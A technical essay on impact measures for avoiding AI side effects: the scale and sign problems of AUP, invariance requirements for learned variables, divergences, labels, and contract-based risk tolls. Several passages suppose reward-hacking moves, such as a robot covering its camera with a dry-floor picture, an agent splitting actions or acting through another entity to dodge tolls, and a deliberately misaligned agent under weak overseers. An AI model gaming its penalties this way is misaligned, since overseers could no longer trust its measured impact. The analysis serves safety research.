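Suppose E is the water level in a tank, which can range from 0 to 10 and is now 5. The robot can fill the tank through an inlet or empty it through a drain. If it breaks the drain, it can still reach a level of 10, but the lowest level it can reach rises from 0 to 5. For a very patient robot, the penalty per time step is 0 with reward E and 5 with reward −E. If it breaks the inlet instead, the penalty is 5 with reward E and 0 with reward −E. The 2019 invariance result doesn't apply here, because it covers only positive values of c. Using both E and −E as auxiliary rewards would remove this dependence on the sign of E.

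The reward can change in more ways when there are several latent variables. The random weights were all positive, so flipping the sign of one variable produces weighted sums that could not have been drawn with the original encoder. With 16 variables there are 65,536 patterns of signs, each with its own family of possible rewards. A standard normal distribution also allows rotations, which change the family again.

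The penalty depends on the scale of the encoder's output because the formula has no term to cancel it. If one encoder's output is c times another's, the penalty is c times as large, as if the designers had multiplied λ by c. Turner and colleagues tried final values of λ from 0.1 to 5. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. An encoder whose output was tens of times larger could in principle have had the same effect. Fixing the latent distribution in advance limits this problem within one laboratory, but another laboratory may fix a different distribution. Designers could not simply restore the 2019 scale term as a sum of attainable rewards, because an encoder's output can be negative and the sum could then be zero.

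A nonlinear change is harder to correct. If breaking the inlet stops the tank from being filled to 10, the penalty for breaking it is 5 when the water level is 5 and 1 when the level is 9. With the cube of the level as the reward, the penalties are 875 and 271. The ratio between them falls from 5 to about 3.2, so no choice of λ makes the penalties match under both encoders.

One guarantee holds for every encoder with outputs between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues prove that if each of two states can reach the other with certainty within k steps, their attainable values differ by at most

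(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

In SafeLife γ was 0.97, so for k = 5 the bound is 4.7, while the largest possible difference is 33.3. The penalty for an action that the robot can quickly undo is therefore never large, whichever variable the encoder has learned. But this is only an upper bound, so it does not ensure that an irreversible action is penalized. In the example above, one of the two rewards gave no penalty for destroying the drain.

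The SafeLife averages cannot show how often such gaps occur. Training agents with an encoder and with its negative in the same environments would test this directly. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the attainable value of most rewards, in which case the sign would seldom matter. On the fourth task, the random projection prevented nearly half of the side effects, which supports their view. On the other three it did less well than the autoencoder, so the choice of reward made some difference.

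### Scores from a panel of overseers

A successor to AUP replaces attainable values with arbitrary scores. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have a panel of overseers, such as smaller language models or simple safety rules, rate each action that a stronger AI system proposes. If q_i is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default action, the penalty is

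Δ(s, a) = Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

The system takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is its own rating of the action. After each step it updates λ by the rule

new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

where η is a step size, the loss records whether something undesirable happened, and α is the rate of undesirable outcomes that the designers will accept. Caution therefore increases after a failure and relaxes otherwise. Overman and Bayati prove that, in the long run, the average loss does not exceed α, even if an adversary picks the situations. They tested the method on a modified set of software repair tasks, with weak overseers and a deliberately misaligned agent, and on text-based games that track ethical violations. In both, the rate of violations came close to the target.

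Flipping the sign of a score has no effect here, because the formula uses the scores directly without maximising them first. Overman and Bayati omit the scale term because they tune λ anyway, and this tuning can compensate over time for a change of units shared by all the scores. If the scores were learned variables, each in its own units, tuning λ would not restore the balance between them.

Calibration also requires someone to observe the loss, so a flood can make the robot more cautious only if the loss signal registers floods. Even then, raising λ does not stop the robot if every score is the same for the flood as for the default action, because Δ is zero. This would happen with a panel that depended only on U₂ while the robot turned the valve.

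## What an impact measure on learned variables would have to satisfy

For scoring an action to be an identifiable task in Xi and Bloem-Reddy's sense, every encoder that fits the photographs must give the action the same score. This condition rules out most simple formulas, but nobody appears to have published a list of what it requires of an impact measure.

The nearest published statement of such a requirement concerns treatment effects. Yao, Huang and colleagues call learned variables causally valid for a quantity g if g(Z) = g(V), meaning that g has the same value on the learned variables as on the true ones. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) applies similar reasoning to measurement bias. It aims to identify only the bias, which requires recovering the latent variable only up to an affine map. Using an impact score as g gives a requirement for each kind of ambiguity in the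 learned variables. The true variables also fit the data, so if every model that fits gives the same score, that is the score the true variables would give.

### Two moves and three encoders

We measure the valve opening V₁ and the water level V₂ in units of their own standard deviations, so each is standard normal in ordinary operation. Both start at 0, and the robot can make one of two moves. In move A, it turns the valve to 2 while the water supply is off, so the level does not change. In move B, it pours in a bucket of water, which raises the level to 1.5.

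All three encoders learned the valve correctly, but their second variables differ. The first learned the level itself. The second learned V₂ + V₂³, which always rises with the level, so even perfect interventions cannot rule it out. The third learned V₁ + V₂, which soft interventions can fail to rule out. Each score in the table is the sum over both learned variables.

| Score | Z₂ = V₂ | Z₂ = V₂ + V₂³ | Z₂ = V₁ + V₂ |
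|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute differences | A 2, B 1.5 | A 2, B 4.875 | A 4, B 1.5 |
| Quantile differences | A 0.477, B 0.433 | A 0.477, B 0.433 | A 0.825, B 0.280 |
| Number of variables that change | A 1, B 1 | A 1, B 1 | A 2, B 1 |

If impact is measured by absolute differences, move A has a larger impact than move B under the first encoder but a smaller one under the second. A penalty just strong enough to stop A and allow B would therefore stop B instead after retraining.

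A quantile is the share of ordinary photographs with a lower value. The starting value of 0 has a quantile of 0.5 and a valve opening of 2 has a quantile of 0.977, so move A scores 0.477. The cubic function stretches the scale of the level but keeps the photographs in the same order, so the quantiles stay the same. The quantiles change under the third encoder because move A now alters two variables instead of one.

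### What each ambiguity rules out

If only the order of the variables is unknown, a score can't give a weight of 1 to the first variable and 10 to the second, because another model may list them in the opposite order. Weights can depend on a variable's place in the graph, such as its number of descendants. This works even if soft interventions reveal the graph only up to transitive closure, which preserves the number of descendants but not the number of direct children.

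A variable's place in the graph is a poor measure of its importance, though. Weighting by descendants gives the least weight to final outcomes, such as water on the floor. Two valves that feed the same tank, one carrying water and the other acid, have the same place in the graph and so must get the same weight.

An impact score can't rely on raw differences between codes, because equivalent models can differ by elementwise transformations. Suppose the score uses only the codes of the outcome and the baseline, and the baseline is 0. Some smooth increasing function keeps 0 at 0 and takes 1 to 100, so one laboratory may record a rise in the level as 1 and another may record the same rise as 100. The score has to be the same for both codes, and this argument works for any two positive numbers, so the score can't depend on the size of a change. It can't depend on the direction either, because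 an encoder may reverse the sign, so it can depend only on which variables changed. A better score has to use something else that equivalent models share, such as the distribution of the codes or the decoded pictures.

Several of the theorems for perfect interventions leave only order and scale undetermined, but this helps less than one might expect. With a single variable, λ can absorb a change of unit. With several variables, each has its own unknown unit. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, review what measurement theory permits in such cases. If every input has its own arbitrary unit, and changing those units may change only the unit of the output, the only continuous formulas are products of powers:

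a · x₁^c₁ · x₂^c₂ · … · x_n^c_n

An impact measure therefore cannot add up changes in different variables. It can multiply them, but the product is a poor measure of impact. If the score is the change in the valve times the change in the level, moves A and B both score zero, because each leaves one variable unchanged.

A weaker requirement is that the score rank any two actions the same way in every model. Suppose the score is continuous and increases with the size of the change in each variable, and turning the valve by 1 scores at least as much as raising the water by 1. Recoding can change the valve's 1 to any small number ε and the water level's 1 to any large number M, so turning the valve by ε must score at least as much as raising the water by M. As ε shrinks to zero, doing nothing must also score at least as much as raising the water by M, which contradicts the assumption that the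 score increases with the water level. If raising the water by 1 scores more instead, the same argument works with the variables exchanged. A continuous score of this kind can therefore meet the requirement only by ignoring one of the variables.

Quantiles avoid this result because they put the variables on a common scale, so one percentile of valve opening counts as much as one percentile of water level. That scale depends on how people usually operate the tank, not on how much damage either change does.

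If the data leave a variable mixed with its surrounding parents, a score can't use that variable on its own. For example, if the robot may turn the valve freely and the penalty is the quantile difference in the learned level, move A incurs no penalty under the first encoder and a penalty of 0.348λ under the third.

A score can still use the group made up of a variable and all its surrounding parents. The surrounding relation is transitive, so the learned versions of the group depend on nothing outside it, and the data determine the group as a whole up to an invertible map. For the original tank, the level's group includes the valve, so no such score can allow valve turns while forbidding changes in the level. With the float gauge attached, the level's group contains only the level, and the needle's group contains the needle and the level.

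### The price of invariance

A divergence between the outcomes with and without the robot's action is unaffected by changes of units. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

½ · (shift / standard deviation)²

Suppose a thermostat holds the water's temperature to a standard deviation of 0.001 degrees, and the robot warms the water by 0.01 degrees. The divergence is 50. If the robot instead raises the water level by one metre in a tank where the level has a standard deviation of one metre, the divergence is only 0.5.

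Other divergences have the same problem. An f-divergence averages a convex function of the ratio of two densities, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is one example. Nielsen and Okamura (2026), in *Group invariance of f-divergences and the Fisher-Rao distance*, prove that if a family of distributions has a symmetry, an f-divergence between two of its members depends only on their relative position. For one variable with an unknown origin and unit, the relative position consists of the shift divided by the spread and the ratio of the two spreads. It doesn't include the absolute size of the shift, which depends on the unit. Total variation, another f-divergence, is almost 1 for the thermostat and 0.38 for the tank, which is the same ranking.

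The score also depends on how precisely the robot predicts. If an action shifts the level by 1, the divergence is 0.5 when the predictions' standard deviation is 1, and 5,000 when it is 0.01. A robot with a better model would therefore assign a much higher impact to the same action.

If designers compute the divergence jointly for all the variables, they do not need causal representation learning. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) gives the general theorem that f-divergences do not change under invertible transformations, and *Cramer-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry* (2013) reports that they are the only divergences with this kind of invariance. Designers could therefore estimate the same number from the photographs, for example by training a classifier to tell the two sets of outcomes apart, without a causal graph or interventions to separate the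 variables. But they could not tell from this number whether the robot had moved the valve, the water or some dust.

Computing a separate divergence for each variable would show how much each one changed, but this requires causal variables. In the tank's original units, shifting the average valve opening by one gives a divergence of 0.5 for the valve, 0.4 for the level and 0.5 for both together. If the learned level is V₂ − cV₁, its divergence can be anything from 0 to just under 0.5, depending on c. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures how much an agent's actions can influence its surroundings in a particular situation, but it also needs someone to supply the causal variables first.

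The weakness of quantiles is that they saturate outside past experience. Raising the standardised level from 0 to 3 scores 0.4987, and raising it to 10 scores 0.5000. If the highest level in 10,000 photographs is 3.7, every higher level has an estimated quantile of 1, so a puddle and a flooded building receive the same score.

Replacing the quantile q with −ln(1 − q) would spread out the extremes. If the level is exactly normal, levels of 3 and 10 map to 6.6 and 53. But 10,000 photographs contain almost no evidence about the chance of a level of 10, so the second number would come from the assumption that the distribution is normal. The designers also have to choose the reference photographs. Move A scores 0.683 instead of 0.477 when measured against the folder with the new valve schedule.

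Decoded distance, which measures how much the picture changes, has no such upper limit, but it depends on how the pictures are compared. Suppose the robot releases a poisonous gas that makes the air shimmer slightly. A few pixels change by a tiny amount, so the decoded distance is close to zero. The divergence could still be large if the shimmer almost never occurs otherwise. If the gas is invisible, the mapping from states to photographs is no longer one-to-one, and no measure computed from the photographs can detect the gas.

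If the designers added a gas sensor to the camera, they would have to decide how many parts per million count as much as a given change in brightness. The units of measurement that Syrota and colleagues rely on help compare changes within one instrument, but they don't determine how to weigh a camera's readings against a gas sensor's.

### Fixing the variables with labels and units

Designers can also remove the ambiguity instead of looking for scores that work despite it, most directly by labelling some photographs with the true valve opening and level. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) starts with an encoder that has recovered the variables up to order and elementwise functions. It then uses labels to learn which variable is which and how to convert each one to a human scale. The method fits each human concept as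 a sum of functions of the learned variables, with a penalty that pushes all but one function towards zero.

The theory guarantees the right matching given enough labels. The number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, but the constants are large. For two variables and simple rescaling, with correlations of at most 1/28, 95% confidence and an error no larger than the label noise, the bound requires about 45,000 labels. The guarantee never covers correlations above 1/14, and the tank's valve and level have a correlation of 0.89. In experiments, the method worked with far fewer labels than the theory requires and much stronger correlations than it allows.

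One of these experiments compared two encoders on simulated data with ten causal variables. The figures are for the linear version of the method.

| Encoder | Wrong matches with 10 labels | With 100 labels | With 10,000 labels | R² with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0.77 |
| iVAE | 56% | 20% | 0% | 0.28 |

R² here measures how well each learned variable predicts the true variable matched with it. With the iVAE, 10,000 labels were enough to match every variable correctly, but the learned variables still predicted the true ones poorly, probably because the encoder had not separated the true variables. This kind of matching can use labels to name a learned variable and correct its scale, but if a learned level also depends on the valve, matching can't remove that dependence.

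Labels can at least reveal such mixing. Yao, Huang and colleagues propose a score called T-MEX, which tests whether a learned variable still depends on one true variable once the others are known. For example, a correctly learned level should not depend on the valve once the true level is known. In a simulation, they added 0.2 times one true variable and −0.1 times another to a well-trained learned variable. With 4,096 labelled samples, the tests detected the additions almost every time. But the tests do not measure how much the mixing would change a penalty.

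Part of the human judgement in labelling is choosing which concepts to label. Fokkema and colleagues assume that people's concepts correspond to the causal variables or, in a more general version, to groups of them. This is plausible for a water level, but less so for a concept like "tidy", which may depend on most of the variables in a room.

Agreeing on units is easier when an instrument already exists, such as a ruler in the picture. If only the scale and origin are unknown, readings at two different levels determine them. Recovering an unknown elementwise function requires readings across the whole range, and there are none for a flood that has never happened. Freezing the latent distributions would also make laboratories agree on the numbers, but it would not link those numbers to centimetres.

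Even when both variables are in familiar units, someone must decide how many degrees of valve rotation are as bad as a centimetre of water, because no set of photographs can determine this.

### Rewards defined on observations

An auxiliary reward defined on photographs does not depend on the encoder's coordinates. The designers could train a classifier to recognise a dry floor and penalise actions that change how long the robot could keep the floor dry.

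This approach requires people to choose the goals and judge example photographs. Lindner and colleagues describe a related method, by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, that learns a separate reward function penalising negative side effects. The robot then optimises that function while staying close to the best policy for its task.

The classifier's errors can depend on the action. For example, it may be accurate overall but mistake wet floors for dry ones more often when the valve is open, because an open valve changes the reflections. Yao, Huang and colleagues check for such errors in the study of ants exposed to a chemical by testing whether the classifier's output is independent of the exposure, given the ants' true behaviour. A designer could run the same test with the robot's action in place of the chemical.

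A reward computed from photographs also gives the robot a reason to control the photographs. If it can cover the camera with a picture of a dry floor, it can preserve this auxiliary reward during a flood.

### Side effects written into a contract

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes treating side effects as an insurance problem. Before each action that affects the outside world, an AI agent pays a risk toll from a limited budget. A contract lists the parts of the world where side effects count, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to other people and security permissions.

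An action has a side effect if it changes the distribution of at least one named component, compared with doing nothing, and the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse the change by itself. This test gives the same answer in any units, because an invertible recoding can't make two different distributions equal. The toll is

ρ(loss after the action) − ρ(loss after a safe default)

where ρ is a measure of risk. The contract fixes the safe default in advance, for example saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. An operator therefore can't choose a default afterwards that makes the toll look small.

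Suppose that opening the valve raises the chance of a flood from 1% to 3%, and a flood would cost $10,000. The expected loss rises by $200. Chen's main example of a risk measure gives more weight to large losses:

ρ(L) = (1/γ) · ln E[exp(γL)]

With γ = 1/10,000 per dollar, the toll is about $332. Since the loss is in dollars, it does not matter whether the robot's model records the water in inches or centimetres. The model still has to predict the two probabilities correctly. Chen allows them to come from a simulator, a causal world model or past records.

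Chen also considers an agent that splits a large action into small ones, and proposes charging for each action the increase in some function Φ of the agent's total exposure so far. If Φ is the square of the number of litres poured, ten pours of one litre add up to a charge of 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100, the same as one pour of ten litres. A divergence that compares each step with the state just before it would not have this property. One shift of 1 standard deviation scores 0.5, but ten shifts of 0.1 score 0.05 in total. Chen's guarantee applies only to actions that the contract counts together, so an agent might still avoid charges by acting through another legal entity.

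According to Chen, the toll is well defined only after a person has chosen the safe default, what the agent does afterwards, the risk measure, the boundary within which actions count together, and the set of possible models of the environment. Chen does not claim that the resulting toll is the only reasonable one. If the contract doesn't mention air quality, the toll for releasing an invisible gas may be zero.

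### Whether human judgement defeats the purpose

An impact measure needs human choices, and leaving them out does not make it neutral. Measures based on quantiles or divergences also contain exchange rates between variables, which depend on how much each variable varied in the past. Such a measure can treat a hundredth of a degree as a hundred times worse than a metre of water, a rule few people would choose. If designers write down the exchange rates themselves, others can inspect them and object.

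People may also need to supply only a modest amount of judgement. To protect the water level, they have to identify it and say roughly how much a change matters, but not which level would be best in every situation, as a complete description of their values would require. For a warehouse robot, a list of a dozen hazards might cover most of the damage its owner worries about.

However, designers turned to impact measures partly because they could not list every vase. A contract is such a list, so it omits the vases nobody thought of. It may even make those vases less safe, because a robot penalized for spilling water on the floor but not for pouring it into the neighbour's garden has a reason to pour it there. Designers could keep adding items and exchange rates until the list covered everything people care about. But they would then have written down most of an objective that the robot could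 pursue directly, so a separate impact measure would add little.

This objection is strongest against contracts and weaker against labels and units. An encoder that recovers the full state also has variables for unlabelled things, so the designers can at least notice when one of them changes. But without a scale, they know only that the variable has changed, not how the robot should respond, and a robot that stopped for every change would rarely finish a task. If they use quantiles to give the unlabelled variables a scale, the robot can tolerate small changes, but an unprecedented disaster may score no higher than the most unusual day on record.
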